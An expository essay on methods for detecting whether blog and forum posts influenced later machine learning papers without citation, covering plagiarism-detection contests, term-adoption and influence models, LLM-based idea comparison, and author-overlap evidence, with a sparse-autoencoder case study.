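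The 2026 contest at PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, focused on finding sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers built and scored it. They used four language models to write fake papers, each based on two to four real arXiv papers on related subjects. Contestants had to find the real papers in a collection of 100,000.

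For the main dataset, a language model merged the abstracts of two papers, shortened the result, and wrote a new paper from the merged abstract and the source texts. For each additional source, the model repeated the process with the new paper and that source. The organizers told it to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks. They then used other language models to select 200 fake papers that were coherent and still contained recoverable traces of their sources.

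The winning team, JLP, used each sentence as a query for both a keyword search and an embedding search, then combined the rankings from all the searches. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, perhaps because a longer passage can mix material from several sources.

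On average, JLP's best system placed about 85% of a fake paper's sources in its top ten results (a recall of 0.854) and about 96% in its top 100 (0.963). Ordinary keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words, had recalls of 0.577 and 0.782. The organizers think keyword search did this well because technical terms often survive heavy paraphrasing.

The organizers also made a second dataset with fewer constraints. They gave one model three papers in a single prompt and asked it to write a new one. They removed faulty outputs, which left 543 fake papers, but did not select for recoverable traces. JLP had not submitted its code, so they could not run its system on this dataset.

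| System | Main dataset, top 10 | Main dataset, top 100 | Second dataset, top 10 | Second dataset, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP's best system | 0.854 | 0.963 | Not run | Not run |
| Fsu-AIGC-Detector's better system | 0.657 | Returned only 10 results | 0.797 | Returned only 10 results |
| ENGsTF's keyword and embedding search | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.774 | 0.925 |
| Ordinary keyword search | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.550 | 0.734 |

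The best recall on the second dataset was 0.797 in the top ten and 0.925 in the top 100, from two different teams. Several systems found more sources there than in the main dataset, even though the organizers had expected the second dataset to be less controlled and more realistic. But the results varied more from one fake paper to the next, and every system failed on more of them. The model could ignore a source or invent material, so some fake papers may have contained little that could be traced.

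These results are impressive for text that a simple fingerprint would probably miss, but a researcher would still have a lot of checking to do. The fake papers in the main dataset had about three sources each, so roughly seven of JLP's top ten results were papers that the model had not used. The contestants also knew that every fake paper had sources and that all of them were in the collection, whereas a researcher looking for an unidentified post behind a real paper knows neither.

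The borrowing in the contest also differed from the kind that usually matters for posts. The models were given the source texts and produced whole papers from them, whereas a researcher who reads a post and develops its idea months later may keep only one step of the argument.

### Why posts are harder to match than papers

Posts can change after publication. Carlini published his account on 8 April 2022 and added the 1% figure in an update on 12 April. A program using a copy saved on 9 April could not match that passage to a paper that copied it. Carlini labeled and dated his update, but many bloggers change posts without saying so.

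Editing can also make it look as if the copying went the other way. Suppose Okell publishes a post in 2023 and adds a paragraph from someone else's paper in 2025. If her page shows only the 2023 date, a program will identify the paper as the copy. Researchers need dated copies of the page to avoid this mistake. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages, has them for some posts but not all.

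Deletion is a more basic problem, because a program cannot compare a paper with a post that no longer exists. Preprints leave a better record. arXiv no longer offers a PDF of the withdrawn version of *A Roadmap for Big Model*, but it still lists the dates of all four versions.

The number of places to look is also much larger. PAN's contestants searched 100,000 papers, while arXiv alone has more than three million, and a post could be on any forum or personal site. Suppose a system ranks the true source fourth in PAN's collection, below three papers that merely look similar. In a collection 30 times as large, with the same mix of subjects, about 90 similar papers would rank above the source, so a researcher who checked only the top ten would miss it.

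The web also contains many copies of the same text. When Broder and his collaborators grouped over 30 million web pages by resemblance, about 12.3 million had at least one close match. A matching page may therefore be a repost, and someone still has to find the original and its author.

Text-matching programs cannot find a source that is missing from their collections. infoDOCKET (2016) reported a licensing agreement that first let Turnitin's users match papers against the full arXiv database. A clean result therefore means only that the text did not match anything in the program's collection.

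A missing source can also lead to a false accusation, as Citron and Ginsparg explain. If two teams independently copy a paragraph from Okell's post, and the program has both papers but not the post, the later team will appear to have copied the earlier one. The error is worse if Okell wrote the later paper herself and reused the paragraph from her own blog, because the program may flag her for copying the team that took it from her.

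Searching a limited set of posts would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could collect dated versions of everything on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and a fixed list of blogs, then measure how much of each post appears in later arXiv papers. They would need to read the matches, because most papers probably copy nothing from these sites, so false matches could outnumber real ones even if the error rate were low. The confirmed matches would give a minimum for the amount of wording copied from those sites, but finding paraphrased ideas would still require a different kind of search.

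## Can an idea be followed after its wording changes?

Language models can often match an idea with a reworded version when given both documents. Methods that count words can show which documents used a new term early, but they can't follow an idea once someone renames it. Nobody seems to have built either kind of tool for blog and forum posts, and the existing tools seldom compare a paper with a post it doesn't cite.

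### Tracking a term

The simplest method is to track a distinctive word or phrase through dated collections of posts and papers. A researcher finds the term's earliest use in each collection, then calculates the share of posts and the share of papers that contain it in each later month. Plotted over time, these shares form the term's adoption curves. Shares work better than counts because the number of arXiv papers keeps growing, so a term can appear in more papers each year even while it is going out of fashion.

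Suppose that "mirror rule," the fictional blogger Ruth Okell's name for her test, first appears in posts in March and in papers in November, then becomes more common in both. The phrase may well have passed from posts to papers, but the dates alone don't show that it did. A blogger can publish an idea the day she has it, while a research team may need months of experiments, so posts could come first even if the bloggers had picked up the term from the team's talks.

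Authors can also add a term when they revise a preprint, so the relevant date is that of the first version containing the term. This may be much later than the date of the first arXiv version.

A program can suggest terms to track. Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, searched 36,645 computational linguistics papers from 1990 to 2019 for words that had suddenly become common. They split the period at each year in turn, divided each word's frequency after the split by its frequency before, and kept the word's largest ratio. For example, a word that appears 4 times in the 2 million words before the split and 90 times in the 3 million after it goes from 2 to 30 uses per million, a ratio of 15. Their top words included "sarcasm" and the neural network designs "bert" and "lstm."

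Their program kept only words made entirely of letters, so it would have discarded the hyphenated "NTK-aware," bloc97's name for his context-window method. It would also have treated "mirror rule" as two ordinary words. A search for terms that began in posts would need to include phrases and odd spellings.

Renaming is a harder problem. The invented figures below are for a case in which some research teams adopt Okell's rule but call it "order-invariant scoring," and no paper uses both names. Each figure is a count per 10,000 documents.

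| Half-year | Posts with "mirror rule" | Papers with "mirror rule" | Papers with "order-invariant scoring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| Fourth | 18 | 2 | 40 |

By the fourth half-year, 42 of every 10,000 papers use Okell's idea, but 40 of those 42 use the other name for it. Someone who tracked only her phrase would conclude that the idea was popular on blogs but hardly reached papers.

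Searching for both names would fix this, but the researcher has to know the second one. Sometimes another document supplies it, as *YaRN* gives Meta's name for "NTK-aware" scaling. Without such a document, a term search can't connect the two names. The catchphrases that Meng and colleagues used to count hidden citations have the same weakness.

### Scoring a document's effect on later language

Statistical models can estimate, from a whole vocabulary at once, how much each document changed the language of later ones. Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018) did this with a dynamic topic model in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*. A topic is a set of words, each with a probability. In a topic about particle physics, for example, "boson" and "quark" would have high probabilities. In a dynamic model, these probabilities can change from one period to the next.

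The model takes in dated texts, along with their authors, institutions and places of publication. For a single topic, its main assumption is roughly:

β(t+1) = β(t) + exp(−β(t)) × Σ ℓ(d) n(d) + noise

Here β(t) is the list of word weights in period t, and n(d) is the number of times document d uses each word in connection with the topic. The sum covers all the documents from period t. ℓ(d) is the document's influence score, and the computer searches for the scores that best explain how the topic changed. If Okell uses "mirror" often and the word then becomes common in writing about language model tests, her post gets a higher influence score. The factor exp(−β(t)) is larger for rare words, so a document's score rises most when it uses a word before the word becomes popular.

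The model gives each document an influence score in each topic. Across 10,331 computational linguistics papers, the overall scores correlated with citation counts at 0.22 to 0.28, depending on the number of topics. An older version of the model, which ignored authors and places of publication, reached 0.18 to 0.22. In physics the correlation was 0.32.

These modest correlations are hard to interpret because a good measure of the influence that citations miss and a measure that is mostly noise would both disagree somewhat with citation counts. One result suggests that the scores contain real information. Gerow and colleagues looked at "sleeping beauties," papers that receive little attention for years and then a burst of citations. An index of how closely a paper fits this pattern correlated at 0.20 with the influence score but only 0.05 with the citation count.

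The scores also depend on how many topics the researcher chooses for the model. In *Supporting Information for Measuring Discursive Influence Across Scholarship*, Gerow and colleagues report that removing a random fifth of the documents changed the scores only moderately (a correlation of about 0.83 between runs). But scores from a one-topic model had a correlation of just 0.26 with those from a 100-topic model. A claim that a particular post was influential should therefore hold up across several reasonable numbers of topics.

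The typical failure is to mistake being early for being influential. The older version gave its highest score in computational linguistics to "Q&A: Already a Success?", a very short 1986 article, written as a humorous interview, that used the phrase "question answering" before it became common. Later researchers may have learned the phrase from the article, but the model would score it highly even if none of them had read it. This is a statistical form of what Merton called adumbrationism, reading a later idea into an older work.

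Adding information about authors and places of publication produced a more plausible top-ranked paper, a 1982 one on translating English into logic. But this correction would probably put blog and forum posts at a disadvantage. In the computational linguistics data, the average author's name lowered a document's score, while the names of some eminent researchers raised it. For physics, Gerow and colleagues also kept only papers with an author and an affiliation that appeared at least twice, which cut the collection from 509,007 abstracts to 251,382. The same rule would exclude most people who post once under a pseudonym.

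Datasets, code and other contributions that aren't words are also easy to miss. The most cited paper in the computational linguistics collection introduced the Penn Treebank, a dataset of sentences with their grammar marked. Gerow and colleagues use it as an example of a paper with many citations but little influence on the wording of later papers. A post like Keller Jordan's on the Muon optimizer, which readers may value mainly for its code, could be missed for the same reason.

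One clear advantage of the method for posts is that it needs no reference lists. James Evans, one of Gerow's coauthors, told the University of Chicago that it could be used on writing without a citation system. Posts and papers could go into the same model, though the author information would need rethinking.

### Treating each use of a word as an event

Soni and colleagues followed individual words instead of topics, looking for words that changed meaning as well as words that became more common. They detected changes in meaning with contextual embeddings, which represent a word by a different list of numbers in each sentence where it appears. For each word, they found the year that best divided its earlier embeddings from its later ones, then trained a classifier to label each use as old or new. "Attention," for example, shifted around 2015 from its everyday sense to a technique in neural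 networks. They found 2,910 changes of meaning and added the 3,000 words whose frequency increased most.

The classifier can separate different meanings of the same word, such as neural attention and human attention, but it can't recognize an idea that has been renamed. It can't connect "mirror rule" with "order-invariant scoring," for example, though they mean the same thing. Separating meanings can also fail. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) describes one study in which embeddings distinguished the senses of "Planck" well, and another in which groupings of the word "theory" mostly reflected sentence structure.

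Each use of a rising word, or of a word in its new sense, counts as an event with a date and a source document. Soni and colleagues fit a Hawkes process to these events. This is a model in which each event raises the rate of later ones, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate for word w at time t is:

λ(t, w) = c(w) + Σ α(pᵢ) κ(t − tᵢ)

The sum covers every use of the word before time t, and the symbols mean:

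- λ(t, w) is the expected rate of new uses.
- c(w) is the background rate, which covers uses that no earlier document prompted.
- tᵢ is the time of earlier use i, and pᵢ is the document that contains it.
- α(pᵢ) is that document's influence. Each document has a single value, which applies to all the words under study.
- κ makes the effect fade. Soni and colleagues used κ(Δt) = e^(−γΔt), where Δt is the time since the earlier use and a larger γ means faster fading.

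Suppose that "mirror rule" has a background rate of 0.5 uses a month and that γ is 0.2 per month. Okell's March post has an influence of 4, and a workshop paper that mentions the rule in June has an influence of 2. By November, eight months after the post and five after the workshop paper, the expected rate is 0.5 + 4e^(−1.6) + 2e^(−1), or about 2.0 uses a month. In practice, the computer starts with the actual uses and finds the values of c and α that make them most probable.

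Soni and colleagues tested whether a paper's influence in its first two years helped predict its citations in the following three. Papers in the top tenth for influence on meaning had 3 times the expected citations of papers in the bottom half. The ratio fell to about 1.2 after the researchers adjusted for each paper's early citations, its topics and its influence score based on word frequency.

They also made forecasts for 18,554 papers published from 2001 to 2014. Adding the score for influence on meaning gave the lowest error in 13 of the 14 years and a better forecast for 57.8% of the papers. The gain was small, with average squared error falling from 0.520 to 0.511. An earlier study, *Follow the Leader* (2019), had found that papers that were early to use words in new senses receive more citations.

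Neither result shows that the papers caused the changes. Soni and colleagues point out that a famous author or a high-quality paper could attract both imitators and citations. Successful forecasts are also weak evidence that the score can detect uncited influence, because they test the score against citations that authors did give.

The model's most serious failure for posts is that it can attribute a word's spread only to the background rate or to documents in its collection. Soni and colleagues warn that it may give credit to "fast followers," the first papers to adopt an idea from outside. If Okell's post were missing from the example above and the background rate stayed the same, the workshop paper's influence would have to rise from 2 to about 4.2 to produce the same rate in November.

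Soni and colleagues grouped events by year because papers tended to come out in batches. The sum includes only earlier periods, so a yearly model could not count Okell's March post as an influence on a paper that November. The context-window method appeared on Reddit and in Meta's paper within a single summer. Monthly data would show the order, but many words would appear too rarely each month for a reliable estimate.

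### Comparing ideas with language models

A language model can compare what two documents propose, so a new name is less of an obstacle to tracing an idea. *Ideas Have Genomes* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) presents one detailed way to record such a comparison and a test built from it, IdeaGene-Bench.

They first divide each paper into small idea objects of six types: the problem setting, a mechanism, an observation, a limitation, a change from earlier work, or a claim. Each object must also point to evidence in the paper, such as a sentence or an equation. They then align the objects in an earlier paper with those in a later one. Objects from the earlier paper are inherited, mutated or lost, and unmatched objects in the later paper are external (brought in from other work) or novel.

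Applied to Okell's post and the university team's paper, with some further invented details, the comparison might look like this:

| Idea object | What happens to it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Okell gives credit only if the answer survives reversing the options | The team keeps the rule under a new name | Inherited |
| Okell claims that an answer that moves was only a guess | The team claims that it shows a preference for certain positions | Mutated |
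| Okell observes one model failing on ten trivia questions | The team leaves this out | Lost |
| A significance test from medical statistics | The team adds it from other work | External |
| A new set of 2,000 exam questions | The team creates it | Novel |

This is more informative than a single similarity score because it identifies what the team could have taken from Okell and what it could not. Zhou and colleagues also require more than a shared subject to count one method as a descendant of another. Faster R-CNN and YOLO both find objects in images, but neither counts as a descendant of the other because they use competing mechanisms. YOLOv2 counts as a descendant of YOLO because it keeps the main mechanism and improves it.

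The best system, GPT-5.5 running in the agent software Claude Code, answered 27.3% of the benchmark's 1,029 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% for GPT-5.5 alone. Later models would probably do better.

An answer earned credit only if every required field was correct, so the 27.3% is not a success rate for detecting influence. One question gives the system eight idea objects in random order and asks it to sort them into two lines of descent, each from earliest to latest. A system that got everything right except for swapping two neighbors would get no credit. If a question had five fields and a system got each one right 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only about 27% of the time.

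The best score was 37.9% on questions about tracing inheritance across papers, but only 17.4% on verifying a proposed lineage, which includes finding a wrong step or a paper that doesn't belong. Checking an accusation that a paper borrowed from a post is more like verifying than tracing. People also find some of these judgments difficult. Annotators agreed on how an idea had changed in 84.7% of cases before they resolved their disagreements.

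*Idea Traces* (Snyder and Heer, 2026) presents a tool for exploring how ideas develop around a paper. The user chooses a paper, and the software collects the works it cites and the works that cite it. A language model then compares the chosen paper with each of the others and lists their similarities and "deltas," or differences. The software finds a short passage in the papers to support each item, and the model uses these passages to refine the item's wording. Finally, the software groups related items and draws a map that links them.

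Ten PhD students each assessed the results for a paper they knew well. Together they rated 110 similarities and deltas on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Rated 5 or higher | Rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 69% |
| Coherency | 79% | 65% |
| Relevancy | 76% | 65% |

These are good ratings for a tool that suggests connections to a reader. They provide little evidence of influence, because nobody asked the students whether one paper had drawn on the other. The study also didn't include pairs of unrelated papers for comparison. The model was told to find similarities, so it might have found plausible ones in those pairs too.

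Vagueness is a typical failure. In one case the model generated the claim that two papers shared the idea that harms from language models "are addressed through downstream mitigation." The student gave this 5 for accuracy but 1 for coherency, partly because "addressed" could mean that the papers solved the problem or only discussed it. A statement that general can fit many unrelated papers.

SciTraj, which Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Does Research Evolve?*, labels relationships on a much larger scale. It contains 573,126 links among 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. Each link has one of six types, such as extending a method, addressing a limitation, carrying out a suggestion for future work or disputing a claim.

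Muntakim and colleagues call SciTraj a typed citation corpus, but its links do not come from reference lists. For four of the six link types, they searched papers for sentences that state a limitation, a future direction, a dispute or a cause, and used a language model to check that the surrounding text supported each sentence. They then linked papers with related content. The other two types depend on very similar abstracts and the number of years between the papers. They used real citations only to check the overall patterns.

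A link in SciTraj can therefore join two papers that do not cite each other, which could help in a search for uncited influence. But it shows only that one paper's content fits something stated or left undone in another. Three annotators checked 300 links and, by majority vote, accepted the label on 79.9%. Precision was 87% for direct extensions and 63% for disputes, where errors often came from phrases such as "in contrast to" that described a difference in method and not a disagreement. For each link, the annotators saw the papers' titles and years, the label and any sentence behind it. For causal links, which made up 185 of the 300, they also saw the surrounding text and the language model's estimate of how likely that text was to support the sentence. From this they could judge whether a relationship was plausible, but not what the later authors had read.

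### Why these tools rarely consider an uncited post

All of these methods depend on which documents someone chose to include. Gerow and colleagues used journals and conference papers, Soni and colleagues used one archive of computational linguistics, and Muntakim and colleagues used selected conferences and journals. For IdeaGene-Bench, experts nominated important papers, and the team added others through citation links, semantic search and its own selection. Idea Traces starts with citations alone. If a paper took its main idea from a LessWrong post without citing it, none of these methods would normally have the post to compare with the paper.

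Idea Traces comes closest to solving this problem because a user can add a document by hand. Vega-Lite, a system for making interactive charts, does not directly cite the influential paper "Brushing scatterplots." When Snyder and Heer added that paper, the software compared the two and connected Vega-Lite's method for selecting data with the older technique. They call the process "citation-agnostic" because it can run on any set of papers. But the user has to suspect a connection first, and the software is designed for documents with a PDF file and an identifier such as a DOI, which forum posts usually lack.

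Searching by meaning instead of following citation links would help, but citations can affect that search too. Simons and colleagues explain that SPECTER, a model that produces embeddings of scientific papers, learned what counts as similar from citation links. SciTraj uses SPECTER's successor, SPECTER2. A model trained this way may be good at finding papers that researchers often cite together but worse at matching a paper with an informal post.

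SciTraj offers some evidence that similarity searches miss connections between communities. Citations crossed the boundaries between its three fields 35% to 100% more often than its similarity links did. Forum writers and conference authors may describe the same idea differently, so a similarity search could miss those connections too.

### What a version for posts would need

A tool for posts would need one collection of posts and papers, with dated versions of both. It should search for candidates by content and give an uncited post the same chance of being found as a cited one. It would also have to divide posts into separate ideas, because a long post may contain several and a paper may use only one. For forums, the collection should include comments, since the useful suggestion is sometimes in a reply.

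The tool could not compare every post with every paper, because 10,000 posts and the 5,290 main-track papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would make about 53 million pairs. A quick search could choose the 100 most promising posts for each paper, leaving 529,000 pairs for a language model to read closely. Dates could rule out many pairs.

Even a small error rate would then make most of the model's flags wrong. Suppose that 200 of those pairs were real cases of uncited borrowing, and that the model found all of them but also flagged 1% of the others. It would produce about 5,290 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. A person would have to check each flag, so the model should show the matching passages from both documents.

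The tool would also need a test with known answers. One could collect papers that credit a post for an idea, hide the reference and check whether the tool finds the post. The test should also include posts on the same subject that came out too late to have influenced the paper. The first group would measure the tool's recall, and the two groups together would show how often it mistakes a shared subject for a shared idea. Recall might be lower for uncited cases, because authors who credit a post may also stay closer to its wording.

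## What do shared authors and acknowledgments show?

An idea can also reach a paper through someone who already knew it and either joined the team or talked to its members. Author lists and acknowledgments record some of these contacts. An author shared by a post and a paper is good evidence that the team had access to the post's idea, but much weaker evidence that the team needed the post.

### Ideas that travel through people

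In the 1960s, a few American sociologists began to ask whether scientists in the same specialty discussed their work with each other or simply read each other's papers. One of them, Diana Crane, studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. She wrote about "invisible colleges," a term the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had used for informal groups of scientists. In 1972 she defined an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a ..." (quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*). In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called the data of that time very limited and explained that the early studies dealt much more with how scientists communicated than with what they communicated. A map of contacts between researchers can therefore show how an idea might have spread, but not which ideas they shared.

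In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed a new type of gas laser from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to British ones. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, mostly by asking each one for the names of others. A search for papers that cited the original articles turned up only one of the seven. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. People learned through visits, phone calls and changes of staff, and four of the 12 main transfers involved somebody moving for a long period. Collins put this down to tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but may be unable to write down.

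Machine learning may depend less on tacit knowledge, because researchers can copy code exactly. But many posts come without code, and a reader may still have to ask the author how to make a method work.

### How to measure author overlap

The researcher first makes a table with one row per person, listing every name and account they use, and then makes one set of post authors and another of paper authors. Collections such as the one Kirchner and colleagues gathered from forums and blogs could supply the first set.

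Author overlap is the share of people who wrote both posts and papers, and it depends on which group is the denominator. Suppose 400 people wrote posts, 3,000 wrote papers and 120 did both. Then 30% of the post writers also wrote papers, but only 4% of the paper writers also wrote posts. The Jaccard similarity, which divides by everyone in either group, is 120/3,280, or 3.7%.

Co-author distance can show that someone outside a team is close to its members. The researcher links any two people who have written something together, then counts the links on the shortest path between the blogger and a team member. If the invented blogger Ruth Okell wrote a workshop paper with somebody who had also written with a member of the university team, she is two links from that member. The network should contain only works that predate the paper being studied, because the paper's own author list would otherwise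 create some of the links.

Some overlap will happen by chance, especially in a small field. If N people work in a field, and *a* of them write a post and a random *b* of them write a paper, the probability of at least one shared author is:

P = 1 − C(N − a, b) / C(N, b)

C(N, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from N. With three post authors and five paper authors, P is about 0.75% in a field of 2,000 people and about 14% in a field of 100. N should therefore count only people who work on the same subject.

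Some authors write far more than others, so they can't be treated as a random draw. A better test pairs each paper with different posts on the same subject from the same year. If 60 of 300 suspected pairs share an author but only 24 of 300 reshuffled pairs do, working in the same specialty probably explains a good part of the overlap but not all of it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) made comparisons of this kind in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using a co-authorship map of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors, the figure rose to 21.5%, so the two groups are somewhat further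 apart than chance would put them.

They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration came from the shape of the network and had little to do with safety and ethics.

The map leaves out preprints and posts. It also leaves out the 78% of authors with only one paper in the collection, because including them would make the network too sparse to analyze. A similar filter on forum data would exclude people who post only once. Roytburg and Miller add that co-authorship measures active collaboration and misses influence through reading. Nobody seems to have published a similar map that links forum posts to papers.

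### A case with one shared author

Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, called a dictionary.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post about their work at the AI company Conjecture. They generated artificial data from known features and showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive, and they said they were publishing early so that others could build on the work.

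In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two small language models. By an automated score, their features were easier to interpret than those from other methods, though this advantage mostly disappeared in the models' last layers.

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey wrote the paper. Only Sharkey also co-wrote the post, which has three authors. The two author lists therefore share one of seven people, a Jaccard similarity of 0.14.

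Cunningham and colleagues introduce their method as "building on" the post, cite it again as evidence that the method can recover true features, and write that it "motivated this work." Their reference entry links to the Alignment Forum but gives the year as 2023. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) dates the post to 2022, so an index that matches works by title and year might count it as two works. Because this influence is cited, the case is a good test of what author overlap can detect.

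A second paper shows that checking for shared authors can miss a connection. In October 2023, the AI company Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which also used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features. None of its 24 listed authors wrote the December post. But the post thanks Trenton Bricken, the paper's first author, for helpful comments, and Tristan Hume, another of the 24, wrote under it that Anthropic had been working on "very similar things." At least two of the paper's authors therefore knew of the work. The paper also says that the post's authors "deserve credit" for focusing on the approach, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several.

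### When the names are wrong

Name matching fails even in this small case. The paper's third author on arXiv, Logan Riggs, appears as Logan Smith in the conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and as "Smith, Logan Riggs" on ML Anthology. His email address on the arXiv version begins with "logansmith5," which helps confirm that these are the same person. A looser rule that compared only surnames and initials would match all the versions with "Smith," but it would also confuse him with Lewis Smith, who has worked on sparse autoencoders too.

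Posts can also be hard to match to a person. Beren Millidge appears on LessWrong as "beren," which is easy to resolve, but bloc97 can't be identified until a paper or a code account connects the pseudonym to a name. A researcher should rely on connections that people have made public, to avoid errors and to avoid exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. An organization's shared account is best recorded as "unknown," because treating it as one person would link everyone who has posted from it.

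Some posts list one author for a team's work. A podcast feed credits only Sharkey for *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, a follow-up from April 2023, but its slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, list Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. Papers can also have inconsistent credits. Anthropic's citation entry includes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is in the acknowledgments but not in the author list at the top.

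The table shows what a program would find if it accepted only exact matches.

| Comparison | Shared names | Share of the first list | Share of the second list | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December post and September paper | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.14 |
| April update, as the podcast feed lists it, and September paper | 1 | 1/1 | 1/5 | 0.20 |
| December post and Anthropic's paper | 0 | 0/3 | 0/24 | 0 |
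| September paper and its own conference version | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |

Commenters sometimes contribute, but none appear in these lists. The December post used a penalty to keep most features inactive. One commenter suspected that the authors had divided this penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so that doubling the dictionary would halve the pressure on each feature. Someone replying for the authors confirmed this, defended the choice and corrected the post, which had omitted the division. Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly" and recalled that Logan Smith, who is listed as an author of the 2023 paper, had identified the problem while working on it. The formula in that paper does not include the division.

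### Acknowledgments, links, code and memory

Acknowledgments can reveal contacts that author lists miss. *The sum of it all* (2016) counts everyone in the author list or the acknowledgments as a contributor, to include informal collaboration. It mentions an earlier computer science study of more than 180,000 acknowledgments, by Giles and Councill (2004). According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Acknowledgement Texts in Web of Science* (2022), Giles and Councill argued that acknowledgments of intellectual help could measure a person's contribution much as citations do.

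That argument works only if one separates intellectual help from other kinds. Cunningham and colleagues thank OpenAI for a grant of model credits, a company for computing, several people for discussions about the design of experiments, others for feedback on drafts, and one person for proofreading. Only the discussions and the feedback are likely to have carried ideas, and even then it is unclear in which direction. The December post thanks Bricken, who may have given its authors an idea, taken one from them, or both.

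Acknowledgments also have gaps. Cunningham and colleagues do not thank Braun or Millidge, so a search of only the acknowledgments would miss that the paper drew on the work of two of the post's three authors. They do thank Adam Jermyn, an author of Anthropic's paper, and Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart. The two papers share no authors, but people on each team gave the other feedback, and acknowledgments are most useful for finding this kind of connection.

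A link to a post, like the footnote in *Code Llama*, rarely shows when the authors first saw the post, but an access date can narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues cite the December post with an access date of 10 May 2023, four months before their paper came out. Authors enter these dates themselves and may update them, so the first visit could have been earlier.

Code repositories can be more precise because they usually keep a dated history of changes. The September paper links to a repository under the account name HoagyC, which also ties that account to Hoagy Cunningham. If a repository's earliest files reproduce a post's experiment, the team very probably started from the post. But programmers can alter the dates or upload finished code all at once, so an empty or late history proves little.

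People's recollections can include details that no file records, such as who suggested what in a conversation, but they are also the easiest evidence to get wrong. Collins quotes a physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea, and he repeats Crane's warning that scientists tend to remember their prestigious contacts. He also draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that new ideas often pass between groups through casual acquaintances. If so, people may be least likely to mention the contacts that matter most.

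Sharkey's recollection is unusually detailed. In a later review of the December post, he wrote that he had supervised the September paper and that the post had probably saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He has a stake in the post's reputation, though he also lists its mistakes. The 40-fold range in his estimate reflects how hard it is to judge one's own influence.

### Did the team need the post?

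Sharkey knew the method before he published the post, so he could have brought it to the paper's team even if he had never written the post. A shared author can therefore make it harder to tell whether a post itself had any effect. A stranger has fewer ways to learn the idea, so showing that a stranger had read the post would be stronger evidence of its influence.

Other evidence suggests that this post did matter. Bricken and colleagues note that Cunningham and Smith partially replicated the post's results before the September paper. A June 2023 write-up of a replication of the artificial-data experiments includes thanks to Sharkey for answering questions, and by September he was a co-author. Most likely, the others started from the post and Sharkey joined them later, although he may have been advising them all along. Together with the access date in May and the statement that the post "motivated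 this work," this evidence strongly suggests that the project grew out of the post. The same people might still have tried sparse autoencoders a few months later without it.

Turning your own post into a paper also raises a different question of credit from borrowing a stranger's. Sharkey co-wrote both the post and the paper, but Braun and Millidge co-wrote only the post, so the citation is the only credit they get in the paper. If Sharkey had written the post alone, leaving it uncited would have deprived only him of credit.

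A study of uncited influence should therefore sort its cases by authorship before it counts them, as Citron and Ginsparg did for copied text. Suppose it finds 100 papers that develop a post's idea without citing it, and 70 of them share an author with the post. In 40 of those 70, everybody who wrote the post also wrote the paper, so nobody else's work has gone without credit. In the other 30, at least one of the post's authors is missing from the paper's author list. Strangers could have borrowed the idea only in the remaining 30 of the 100 papers, which share no author with the post, and some of those teams may have thought of it themselves.

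## How can influence be told from independent discovery?

For a single paper, the best evidence of influence is a dated record of what its authors read and did, or their statement that they used a particular post. For a large set of posts and papers, an experiment can measure the average influence, although it can't identify which papers changed. A post's similar content and earlier date are weak evidence of influence, because people who work on the same problem often have the same idea.

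### Why similar ideas appear together

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, historians, lawyers, engineers and others had been noticing and pointing them out for a century and a half.

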